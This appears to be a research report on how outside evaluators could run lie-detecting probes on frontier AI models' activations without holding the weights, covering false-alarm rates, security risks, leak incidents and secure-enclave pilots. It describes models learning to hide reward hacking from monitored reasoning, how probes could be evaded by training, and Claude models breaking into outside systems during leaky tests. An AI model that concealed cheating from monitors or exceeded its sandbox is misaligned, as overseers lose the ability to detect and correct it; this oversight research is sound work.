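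Instructions to lie create a second ambiguity, because the model may treat them as a request to play a part. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so that a statement that contradicts its usual answer is honest in context. Researchers can distinguish such cases by varying the scenario. For example, if the model tells the same story even when the listener obviously doesn't believe it, that suggests a habit. This requires many queries but no access to activations.

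Hollinsworth's team avoided part of the problem by looking only for statements that the model believes to be false. These are easier to label, but this approach misses true statements that mislead. Smith and colleagues consider it useful but insufficient, and note that most of their objections also apply to black-box lie detectors. An outsider can therefore certify that a probe catches certain lies by a particular model, but not that it catches scheming, because no one has yet assembled the examples needed to test that.

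### When lies are rare

Even an accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a model gives a million replies, of which 100 are lies, and a probe catches 90% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It will flag 90 lies. It will also flag 1% of the 999,900 honest replies, or about 10,000. If *p* is the share of replies that are lies, *r* the share of lies the probe catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

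*p*·*r* / [*p*·*r* + (1 − *p*)·*f*]

which here comes to 0.9%. For half of the alarms to be real, the probe could raise only about one false alarm per 11,000 honest replies.

The same probe would do well in a test designed to provoke lying. If 100 of 1,000 replies were lies, it would flag 90 of the lies and only nine of the 900 honest replies. An impressive result before release is therefore little evidence of how useful the alarms will be once the model has millions of users.

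Someone has to check which of the 10,000 alarms are real, which would take one person more than 300 hours at two minutes each. A second monitor could narrow them down, much as Google's Gemini probes pass uncertain cases to a language model. If the second monitor had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, 81 lies and about 100 false alarms would remain. In practice, the two monitors may well make mistakes on the same replies.

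Whoever reads the scores also needs the transcripts. A flagged falsehood may be a line in a story, an honest mistake or something the user asked for. To judge it, the reader needs the rest of the conversation, any instructions the model received and the results from any tools it used. Giving an outsider only the scores protects the developer's secrets and the users' privacy, but the outsider then cannot judge the alarms.

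Scores alone could still reveal a large change in the total. The number of false alarms would vary by chance by about 100 from one batch of a million replies to the next, so the 90 real detections would be hard to distinguish from that variation. If the model began to lie 1,000 times per million replies, the total would rise by about 800, which would be noticeable. This assumes that the false-alarm rate stays the same, but it could change if users began asking for different things.

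### When training affects the signal

A monitor can also stop working because of how a developer trains the model. Suppose the developer rewards the model for doing a task and subtracts a penalty when a monitor detects cheating:

*R* = task reward − λ × monitor score

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. The model can increase *R* by cheating less or by cheating in ways that the monitor doesn't detect. Training favours whichever change raises the reward, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

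Google reported an accidental case of this in October 2026. It had applied a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimated the effect using a small training run separate from any production model. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

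Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving while it was getting worse. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Other developers have made similar mistakes. Hollinsworth and colleagues mention many incidents in which training accidentally put pressure on a leading model's reasoning.

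Google's figures cover written reasoning, and it is uncertain how far they apply to activations. The incentive to evade monitoring would be the same if a developer put a probe's score in the training formula. Training changes the weights, which determine the activations. A linear probe measures activations along a single direction, *w*, so training could reduce the score while the same information survived in other directions. A larger probe that reads several layers would probably be harder to evade in this way, but the incentive would remain.

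Activations may also remain more reliable than written reasoning. A model can leave a sentence out of its reasoning without doing the task any differently, but if it cheats, some part of its computation has to produce the cheating. That computation should leave some trace in the activations, though a given probe may not be able to read it. If the penalty applies only to words, as it did in Google's experiment, it doesn't directly train the model to hide anything from a probe. An internal monitor might therefore be most valuable when the written reasoning has become unreliable, though Google's experiment didn't test this.

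The same reading can therefore mean different things to an outsider, depending on how the developer has used the monitor. Smith and colleagues list training models to deceive less as one possible use for a deception detector. A developer that does this can no longer offer the detector's low scores as independent evidence of honesty. So an evaluator needs to know which monitors contributed to the training reward, including by accident, and activations don't contain that information. One safeguard is to use a probe that the developer has never had and so can't train against.

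### What the developer would have to provide

For many monitors, an outsider needs selected activations, not a copy of the weights. The lie probes in Goyal's study used one vector per layer for each reply, averaged over the reply's tokens. Each Llama vector has 8,192 numbers and takes up about 16 kilobytes at the precision the researchers used. One layer's activations for 3,000 replies would take up about 50 megabytes, while the model's 70 billion weights would take up about 140 gigabytes at the same precision. When the researchers compressed each vector to 256 numbers by randomly mixing its entries, logistic regression on Llama's layer nearest the output reached 0.989, against 0.998 with the full vector.

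An evaluator can also prepare much of the training material without the developer. Hollinsworth's team labelled most of its transcripts using facts stated in the conversation, so the same labels work for any competent model. Nearly all the transcripts came from models other than the ones the probes monitored. An evaluator could send such a collection to a developer, ask for activations from certain layers and fit a probe on its own computers. The evaluator could send the same collection again after the developer updates the model.

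A single delivery of activations wouldn't be enough, though, because the evaluator must be able to add new kinds of lies when a probe fails to transfer, insert follow-up questions, and test what the model believes under neutral conditions. The evaluator also needs to help choose which layers it receives. The layer nearest the output is a sensible default for instructed lies, but the layer nearest the input helped expose falsified responses, and Hollinsworth's probes used six layers between 30% and 90% of the way through the model. Goyal and colleagues recommend that auditing rules specify access, data and compute together for each purpose.

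Anthropic could not have built its translation tool or run its steering experiments with only selected activations. An outsider repeating that work would need to run code on the weights or have the developer run it for them.

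## What are the security and trade-secret risks of outside access?

An outsider who runs code on a model's weights comes close to the developer's most valuable asset. Even an outsider who receives only activations learns things competitors would like to know. Developers restrict access partly for these reasons, which leaves evaluators without the information they need.

Hurel and colleagues produced the most detailed map of these risks in their May 2026 report for RUSI. They held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts from governments, evaluators, security firms and leading AI developers. Google, which supported the project, is also one of the companies that would have to grant the access. The report covers only private evaluators and independent researchers, so it can't show whether a government body would be a safer choice. It names seven risks:

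- **Model theft:** someone obtains a working copy of the model, either by taking the weights or by training an imitation on its answers (distillation).
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the training process to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model, for instance by planting a hidden behaviour.
- **Jailbreak or safety bypass:** someone gets the unaltered model to ignore its safeguards.
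- **Accidental exposure:** a mistake makes sensitive material available.
- **Credential compromise:** someone steals an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence:** an evaluator's access stays open after the work ends, and someone exploits it.

Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible result of the other seven. They then rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access helps but isn't the main route, and "low" that it contributes little or only indirectly. Here are their ratings for the three kinds of access that matter most for monitors:

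| Risk | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Changing its internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | N/A |
| Model manipulation | N/A | N/A | High |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Medium | N/A | High |
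| Weaponisation (outcome) | Medium | Medium | High |

The column for reading internals combines activations with weights, which makes it hard to apply to a probe. Its theft risk is rated "high" because someone could copy the weights directly, but a file of recorded activations can't run as a model. The rating therefore fits someone building a translation tool from the weights much better than someone fitting a lie probe using recorded activations.

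The column for changing internals has a similar problem because it covers both retraining, which alters a model permanently, and steering, which lasts only for a particular run. An evaluator who steers a separate copy on the developer's machines can't affect what users receive. The matrix also oddly has no rating for access persistence when an outsider reads internals, even though a continuous monitor would need access for months.

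### Why limited access can still be dangerous

Hurel and colleagues conclude that risk is a gradient, and that dividing access into safe black-box and dangerous white-box types is too simple. They give querying a model their highest rating for jailbreak risk, and it can also contribute to theft. In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have misused an ordinary customer interface by sending large numbers of automated queries to OpenAI's models to train its own.

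Limited access can also lead to more serious harm. A list of failed safety tests, for example, shows an attacker where a model's defences are weak. A leaked probe could similarly help someone avoid setting it off.

The risk also depends on which version of the model evaluators can use. Outside evaluators sometimes query versions without safety training to find out what the model could do if its safeguards failed. In their January 2026 paper on levels of access, Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use such a version for help with a cyberattack. Even with only black-box access, that evaluator could do more immediate harm than someone with a file of activations.

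The ratings are expert judgements, not measured probabilities. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They say that some of the threats are hypothetical and that developers disclose few incidents. Many of their examples come from outside AI evaluation.

### Four things a developer could lose

A copied model would be the largest loss and the hardest to undo, because the developer couldn't fix flaws in the copy, switch it off or stop people from passing it on. The developer would lose sales, and the public would bear much of the risk of misuse.

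Partial reconstruction from internal signals would probably do much less harm. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design from word probabilities alone. Anyone who receives an activation vector can learn some of this directly by counting its entries. But a competitor who knew these details would still need the data, computing power and skill to train a comparable model. Hurel and colleagues rate reading internals as a medium risk for reconstruction and access to training data as a high one.

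Training know-how may be worth more to a competitor than activations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit knowledge, such as a company's research strategy, from tacit knowledge, such as how its engineers improve an agent's performance. An evaluator can't return tacit knowledge the way they can return documents, and one who works for several developers might pass it on without meaning to. This is a particular problem for internal monitoring because the evaluator needs to know which monitors the developer used in training, which is part of the know-how the developer wants to protect.

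Outside reviewers who work at a developer's offices also pick up incidental knowledge. They may overhear a conversation or see a system unrelated to their review. Staff may share things they wouldn't put in writing, including worries they haven't raised with management. The developer would see this as a leak, but it may be one of the most useful parts of a safety evaluator's visit.

The same paper argues that on-site work can still be safer for the model itself. Remote evaluators often need logins that work over the internet, and stolen logins are one of the most common ways into an organisation's systems. On site, the developer can supply the computers, escort visitors and check what they take away. Working on site may therefore reduce the risk of losing the model but increase the risk of losing know-how. Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site evaluation in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box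 GPAI Evaluations* (2025) but considered it unfeasible at the time. A year later, the evaluator METR carried out the first such assessment of a leading developer's internal systems, at Anthropic.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta announced its language model LLaMA and invited outside researchers to apply for it. CyberScoop reported that Meta approved applicants case by case and gave them full access to the model and its weights. On March 3, a week after Meta began taking requests, somebody posted a link to a copy on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Anyone could then download the model and alter it. The magazine Vice, cited in Fortune (2023), described the incident as the first public leak of a large technology company's proprietary AI model.

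In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta about LLaMA, which the company had shared to help researchers study problems such as bias, toxic output and misinformation. Their letter, which Hawley's office published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), describes the protections as seemingly minimal. The senators accepted that having the full model allows research that closed systems make difficult. They asked how many people had received the weights. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers query the model remotely or run it in a restricted environment that Meta controlled, either of which would have let them work without their own copies.

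The leak is strong evidence against handing out copies. One recipient was enough to defeat the approval process, and Meta couldn't take the model back. It is much weaker evidence against letting a few evaluators run code under supervision, which Meta didn't try. Meta also had less to lose from a leak than a company that sells access to a closed model. It said it would keep sharing its research, and the senators noted that its chief AI scientist had called open models key to Meta's commercial success.

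### Breaches through vendors and contractors

More recent cases involve outsiders who had a business relationship with a developer. In April 2026, a small group gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they got in through a contractor's environment on the day Anthropic announced its programme for sharing the model. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that one member was an Anthropic contractor. The group also used information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

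These reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights. They had used it continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its report. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. In the terms of the RUSI matrix, the group could only query the model. Even so, this was a serious failure, because Anthropic had limited who could query this model due to its hacking ability.

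In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had reached Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they got in through other companies' software for sales, human resources and IT. Anthropic confirmed that they had reached a limited set of these systems. According to Cathedral, the exposed material included salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) also lists some customers' contact and account details. Anthropic said the agents did not reach the model weights, its source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

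The companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic said that Cathedral had overstated the national security implications and hadn't disclosed all of its testing, while Cathedral said that it had minimized its access to data. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral spent days attacking Anthropic's own software before turning to a vendor's. Anthropic also said that it had cut off the access on the day Cathedral reported it, and had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the same flaws.

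If Anthropic's account is right, its strongest defences protected the model weights, its most valuable asset, and the breach exposed less protected information. But internal messages and meeting transcripts can contain training know-how, so the breach may have exposed something valuable even if no weights were taken. An evaluator's reports and notes need protection too, because they could end up in the same kind of ordinary business software.

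A smaller case shows how a contractor can expose know-how by accident. Hurel and colleagues describe how a company working for Anthropic left an online folder open to anyone. The folder contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. Nobody has reported any malicious use of it.

None of these outsiders was a safety evaluator with access to activations. The closest case involving an evaluator was a break-in rather than a leak. The Deep View, a newsletter, reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three other organisations during tests that Anthropic ran with Irregular, an outside evaluation partner. Badly configured test environments had let the models reach the internet, and Anthropic found the break-ins when it reviewed more than 141,000 test transcripts. Working with an outside evaluator can therefore lead to harm even if the evaluator keeps every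 secret, so a developer has to check the test environment as well as the people.

### How much risk do outsiders add?

A developer's own staff already have access to valuable secrets, and some of them may be disloyal. In 2025, US prosecutors brought new charges of economic espionage and trade-secret theft against a former Google employee, involving information about the data centres where Google trains its models. In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recording device to capture conversations about the company's technology, as ABC News reported in *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI found the device around September 30, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that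 the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

Honest staff can also expose secrets by mistake. In late March 2026, human error at Anthropic led to two exposures within days of each other, according to Digital Applied's company blog (2026). One revealed an unreleased model, and the other revealed about 512,000 lines of source code.

A fair comparison therefore looks at how much an evaluator adds to the existing risk. Suppose that *n* people have sensitive access and that each has a chance *q* of leaking something serious in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is

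1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

As an invented example, if 500 employees each have a one in 10,000 chance of causing a security breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach is about 4.9%. Adding five evaluators who are as trustworthy as the staff would raise this by about 0.05 percentage points, leaving the company's security risk roughly the same.

However, this calculation covers only the risk from the evaluators themselves. Their employer may have its own computers, logins and suppliers, and a weakness in any of these gives attackers another way in. The Mythos and Cathedral incidents were failures of this kind. Five trustworthy evaluators who keep activations on a poorly protected server could add far more than 0.05 points. If they work only on the developer's machines, much of this risk disappears, though they still have to send their reports somewhere. Secure enclaves are designed to provide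 similar protection for remote work.

An evaluator who works with several developers is also an especially attractive target, because one successful attack could expose all of them. Government bodies with deep access have the same problem, as breaches at bank regulators show. A developer that admits several evaluation organisations, as Anthropic plans to, takes on the risks of each one.

Outsiders can also reduce the overall risk of a leak. During its assessment at Anthropic, METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. Fixing such flaws might prevent a breach unrelated to the evaluator.

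### Cooling-off periods

In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues conclude that, with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could in some respects pose less risk of transferring know-how than the developer's own staff. An employee who resigns might soon join a competitor, bringing years of tacit knowledge. An evaluator usually knows less and could be required by contract to wait before joining a competitor.

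The main precedent for restricting evaluators' later employment is a US rule that makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. It only partly fits, because it keeps examiners from favouring a future employer, while an AI developer would want to stop evaluators from working for its competitors. That restriction might be difficult to enforce in California, where several leading developers are based, because state law voids most agreements that prevent people from joining a competitor. A waiting period set by statute would be more dependable than one in a private contract.

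A waiting period also doesn't cover an evaluator who assesses two competing developers in the same month. A developer could ask for different people to do the two assessments, but few organisations have enough qualified staff for that. Separating the staff would also lose some of the benefit of experience, since someone who has seen several companies' monitors can more easily tell when one is weak.

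### When is access worth the risk?

A developer or regulator can compare the two sides with a simple condition. Outside access is worth granting if

Δ*D* × *H* > Δ*L* × *C* + *K*

Δ*D* is the added chance of catching a serious problem in time, and *H* is the harm avoided by catching it. Δ*L* is the added chance of a leak, *C* is the damage the leak would do, and *K* is the cost of running the arrangement, such as staff time, vetting and secure rooms. If several kinds of leak are possible, each needs its own Δ*L* and *C*, because losing a set of notes is much less serious than losing the weights.

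Catching a problem requires several things to go right, so Δ*D* is itself a product:

Δ*D* = *π* × (*d*₁ − *d*₀) × *a*

Here *π* is the chance that a serious problem exists, *d*₀ is the chance of detecting it without the outsider, *d*₁ is the chance of detecting it with the outsider, and *a* is the chance that somebody acts on the alarm in time.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a model has a serious hidden problem. The developer alone would detect it 30% of the time, and an outsider's monitor would raise this to 45%. Somebody acts on half of the real alarms. Then Δ*D* is 0.02 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.0015, or 0.15%. If the harm avoided is $20 billion, the expected benefit is $30 million a year.

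If adding five evaluators raises the chance of a leak by 0.05 percentage points, and a leak would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is $5 million. Running costs of another $5 million bring the total to $10 million, so access is worth granting. It would remain worthwhile until the added chance of a leak reached 0.25%, or one in 400.

This table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which changes two:

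| Invented scenario | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Grant access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | $30 million | $10 million | Yes |
| Running costs double | $30 million | $15 million | Yes |
| Monitor raises detection by only 2 points | $4 million | $10 million | No |
| Somebody acts on only one real alarm in ten | $6 million | $10 million | No |
| Outsider holds a copy, and the added leak risk is 1% | $30 million | $105 million | No |
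| Same copy, but the harm avoided is $200 billion | $300 million | $105 million | Yes |

Running costs have little effect on the result, which depends mostly on how much the monitor improves detection, how bad the undetected problem would be, whether anyone responds, and how likely the arrangement is to cause a leak. Nobody has measured how often an outside monitor catches a serious problem that the developer missed. The probes that Goyal and colleagues tested were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of lies but much worse on new ones, so even an evaluator with good laboratory results can't be confident about *d*₁ − *d*₀. Estimates of *H* could differ by a factor of a hundred or more, depending on whether one expects a costly software failure or a catastrophe.

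Charnock and colleagues suggested in January that the benefits of expanding access might outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often agree to outside assessments that no law requires. But most of those assessments involved much less access than an internal monitor needs, so the companies' willingness to allow them is weak evidence about Δ*L* for activations or weights.

The developer and the public may also get different answers from the same formula. If the developer expected to bear only a tenth of the harm in the original example, it would weigh a $3 million benefit against $10 million in costs and refuse access, even though the public could still be better off with it. A leak can also harm people outside the company, because a stolen model might help criminals or a hostile state. A developer that considers only its lost sales may therefore protect the weights too little and grant too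 little access.

Some of these quantities depend on the terms of access. Keeping the weights on the developer's machines lowers Δ*L*, and access that expires automatically limits how long a forgotten login works. Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for all the technical controls they list, so the developer would pay much of the running cost unless somebody else did. In the original example, the benefit would double if somebody acted on every real alarm, the same gain as from doubling the monitor's improvement in detection.

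## Can an outsider run a monitor without holding the weights?

An outsider can run a monitor without receiving the weights. The developer can return chosen internal signals over a network, let an evaluator use company machines in a locked room, or load the model into a secure enclave together with the evaluator's monitor. These designs differ mainly in what each side has to accept without checking.

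### Remote interfaces

With a remote interface, the evaluator sends text to the developer's servers, which run the model and return agreed signals, such as the activations from one layer. *vLLM-Lens*, an open-source library from the UK AI Security Institute, could already do the reading. It works on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. On five open-weight models, a full evaluation took two to six minutes. The largest, Kimi-K2.5, has a trillion weights and took 4 minutes 26 seconds, so model size isn't the main obstacle. The library covers only a small part of what researchers can do with a model's internals, although its developers say coding agents can extend it fairly easily.

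The developer and the evaluator have to decide where the probe runs. If the developer sends activations, the evaluator can keep the probe private, but the developer reveals more information about the model. If the evaluator uploads the probe and receives only scores, the developer reveals very little, but it can copy the probe and train the model against it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes an earlier proposal for a flexible interface that would support many kinds of audit, but the developer would have to view and approve all the audit code.

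Either way, the developer can see every test, and the evaluator can't be sure which model produced the signals. Goyal and colleagues found that early-layer activations can help expose a false response. But that check compares the activations with the text the evaluator sent, so a developer could pass it by running a different model on the correct text.

### Locked rooms

In a locked-room review, the evaluator works at the developer's premises on a computer the developer owns and configures. The computer can reach the model but not the internet. Under terms set by contract, staff inspect any files or notes before the evaluator takes them away.

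The main advantage of working inside a developer's systems is flexibility. An evaluator who finds an odd activation can write new code, steer the model and look again the same afternoon. A remote interface allows only the operations its designers included. Charnock and colleagues argue that working inside the developer's systems makes assessments deeper and more flexible.

But the evaluator gives up a good deal of privacy, because the company could record every prompt and every line of code typed on its machine. The evaluator also has to trust the company's claim that the model in the room is the one its customers use. Bucknall and colleagues raise the privacy problem for every arrangement that keeps the model on the developer's servers, including those Casper and colleagues proposed for white-box audits.

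### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is meant for cases where neither side wants to rely on the other's computers. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain where its guarantees come from in *Double Blind Evals*. The chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The maker also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so the machine's owner sees only scrambled data.

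Attestation, the chip's signed statement about which program it is running, relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing one character gives a completely different hash. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of its software, from the firmware up to the application, and the chip signs the results. If the source code is public and always builds into the same file, anyone can rebuild it and check that the hashes match. The source code for the lowest layers is not public, so users have to trust the chip maker for those.

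A run with a lie probe would go roughly as follows. The steps come from a procedure that Trask and colleagues used for test questions, not for a probe.

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on what to run and which results may leave. One of them starts an enclave, for example at a cloud provider, and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. The chip signs a report containing the hashes of the enclave's software. The report also includes a new public key, which each side uses to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside this enclave.
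3. Each side checks the report before sending anything secret. It verifies the signature, compares the hashes with the ones it expects, and looks for a random number that it has just supplied. The random number shows that nobody is replaying an old report.
4. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the code for running the model. The evaluator sends the encrypted probe, its threshold and the test conversations.
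5. Each side reviews the other's code without seeing the weights, the probe or the conversations. The enclave runs the code only after both sides approve.
6. The model processes the conversations, and the probe turns the activations into scores.
7. The enclave sends the agreed results, such as an AUROC and a false-alarm rate, to whoever is entitled to them. It then shuts down and destroys its keys.

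The code in step 5 may itself contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. Such a list includes functions for adding two arrays of numbers but none for opening a network connection. A reviewer who doesn't know what the hidden code computes can then still be fairly confident that it can't send the tests or the weights anywhere. Each side can also supply a fake model or dataset in the right format, so that the other can write and debug its code beforehand.

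This procedure works for tests that an evaluator can write in advance. It is awkward for exploration, where the evaluator writes new code in response to each result and both sides would have to approve it. *INTCC* (2026) proposes dividing the system in two. The evaluator would type commands in an ordinary interactive program, which would pass them to an attested part holding the sensitive data. Results could return only through release functions that both sides had already approved. These functions might, for example, let an evaluator try any number of probes but see only each probe's accuracy.

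### What the pilots ran

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small trial in 2024 run by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for enclave runs, with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions. Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds of that time.

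Even as designed, the setup did not keep everything secret. The evaluator could see the model's architecture, and according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), Anthropic could see the code that fed the questions to the model.

In August 2026, Google announced a pilot in which it and the outside testers both had real secrets to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents the pilot as a way to keep test questions from leaking into a model's training. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite using prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own private prompts on harmful content. Google saw neither the prompts nor the replies, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a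 proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

Google hasn't said how large this model is, but it ran on a single H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which holds at most 40 billion weights at two bytes each. Google's largest models probably wouldn't fit. The evaluators read only the model's replies, so they didn't test the enclave with an internal-state monitor.

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, tested internal readings. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the think tank ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, in an enclave with eight H200 processors, using vLLM-Lens as the evaluation software. Pour Demain's wider design would let an auditor record activations, steer the model, obtain gradients and see which parts of the network handle each token.

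| Pilot | Model | Size | What the evaluator read | Was the model secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute, 2024 | GPT-2 | Small | Outputs | No |
| Google, AVERI and Singapore's institute, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Undisclosed, on one processor | Outputs | Yes |
| Pour Demain, 2026 | GLM-5.1 | About 744 billion weights | Activations | No |

None of the three pilots involved reading activations from a closed model. Between them, the last two covered nearly all the technical pieces, though separately, but a test on an open-weight model can't show what objections a closed model's developer might raise to having its activations read.

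Pour Demain's speed results are encouraging for one-off tests. The enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% in normal use and by 33.4% when the software was set up to read activations. Normally the main processor records a long sequence of instructions once, and the graphics processor replays it for each token. vLLM-Lens has to turn this shortcut off to copy activations out of each layer, so the two processors exchange many more messages, all of which the enclave has to encrypt.

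The monitoring software added more time than the encryption. On another model in the same tests, a run without an enclave took 0.445 seconds normally and 1.567 seconds with activation reading. With both activation reading and an enclave, it took 2.168 seconds, about five times as long as the normal run. A developer might accept that slowdown for a test of a few hours, but not for a service with millions of users. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest using the slow mode only for the layers that a monitor reads, but nobody has yet built this into vLLM-Lens.

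Many of the people reporting these results have a professional interest in enclaves. McCann-Sayles and Verma work on Tinfoil's enclave platform, which hosted the test. Alejandro Tlaie Boria, who led the work at Pour Demain, has run OpenMined's AI-audit work since September 2026, according to OpenMined. But others can easily repeat the measurements because the model and the monitoring software are public.

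### The parts still missing

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes two things a full system for internal readings would need beyond the enclave. The first is an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface", a standard set of commands that returns analytical signals without revealing the weights. Because the commands are standard, an evaluator wouldn't have to write new software for every developer, and the developer could review them once. The second is a controlled channel for releasing results, which limits how much of the model an evaluator could extract.

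According to the paper, the enclave technology is ready for production use, but the instrumentation layer exists only as a design. The paper proposes a pilot facility to build and test it. vLLM-Lens supplies some of the necessary functions but wasn't designed around secrecy. Trask and colleagues also note that the largest models need clusters of many machines, and they plan to extend the enclave across such a cluster next. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise finds a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those that anyone has implemented.

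The ICML paper also describes three deployment layouts that distribute trust differently, so that more developers might agree to take part. The machines' location matters because someone with physical access has more ways to attack them. In their account of the 2024 trial, Trask and colleagues say that the developer, the evaluator, or an outside cloud provider could host the enclave. The evaluator's tests are more exposed if the developer hosts it, and the weights are more exposed if the evaluator does. An outside host is a compromise, though the developer then has to send encrypted weights to another company's building.

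Enclave hardware has known vulnerabilities and lacks security certification, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that newer products trade some resistance to physical attack for speed. ANSSI still considers enclaves a significant extra layer of defence but warns that they can't secure a whole system on their own. A developer would therefore want guards, access logs and output limits around an enclave that holds its best model.

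### How much may leave?

An output limit protects the weights even if the evaluator's code is malicious. Consider a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes in total. It has 80 layers, and each layer produces a vector of 8,192 numbers for every token. The full activations for one token take up

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 megabytes

A reply of 1,000 tokens therefore produces 1.3 gigabytes, and 107 such replies produce as much data as the weights themselves. The table compares this with smaller outputs, assuming four bytes for a score and about four for each token of text:

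| What leaves for each 1,000-token reply | Size | Replies needed to reach 140 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from every layer and token | 1.3 gigabytes | About 107 |
| Activations from one layer, every token | 16 megabytes | About 8,500 |
| One layer's activations, averaged over the reply | 16 kilobytes | About 8.5 million |
| The text of the reply | 4 kilobytes | 35 million |
| One score | 4 bytes | 35 billion |

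The activations from 107 replies can match the weights in size without containing them. But hidden code could copy weights into a file that looks like activations, and a reviewer would struggle to tell the two apart because both are long lists of numbers.

If only scores can leave, the same trick is too slow to be practical. A million replies a day produce 4 megabytes of scores. Code that replaced every score with a piece of the weights would take about 96 years to copy the model, or 24 years if it stored each weight less precisely, in half a byte. If the daily limit were 100 megabytes, copying would take between one and four years, which may be longer than the model remains valuable.

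An evaluator can still get useful evidence within these limits. Judging an alarm usually requires the text of the flagged reply, and the text of 10,000 flagged replies is only about 40 megabytes. If the replies come from the evaluator's own tests, releasing them doesn't expose any customers.

A limit on output size can't protect small secrets such as the number of layers, which fits in a single byte. McCann-Sayles and Verma point out that even the size of the weights or the serving code can be highly sensitive, and the team that ran the 2024 trial warned that in a large cluster, the timing of messages between processors might reveal proprietary details. A developer that wants to protect its architecture has to control the kinds of output as well as the volume, for example by releasing one combined score from several layers instead of a score for each.

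### Is the tested model the one people use?

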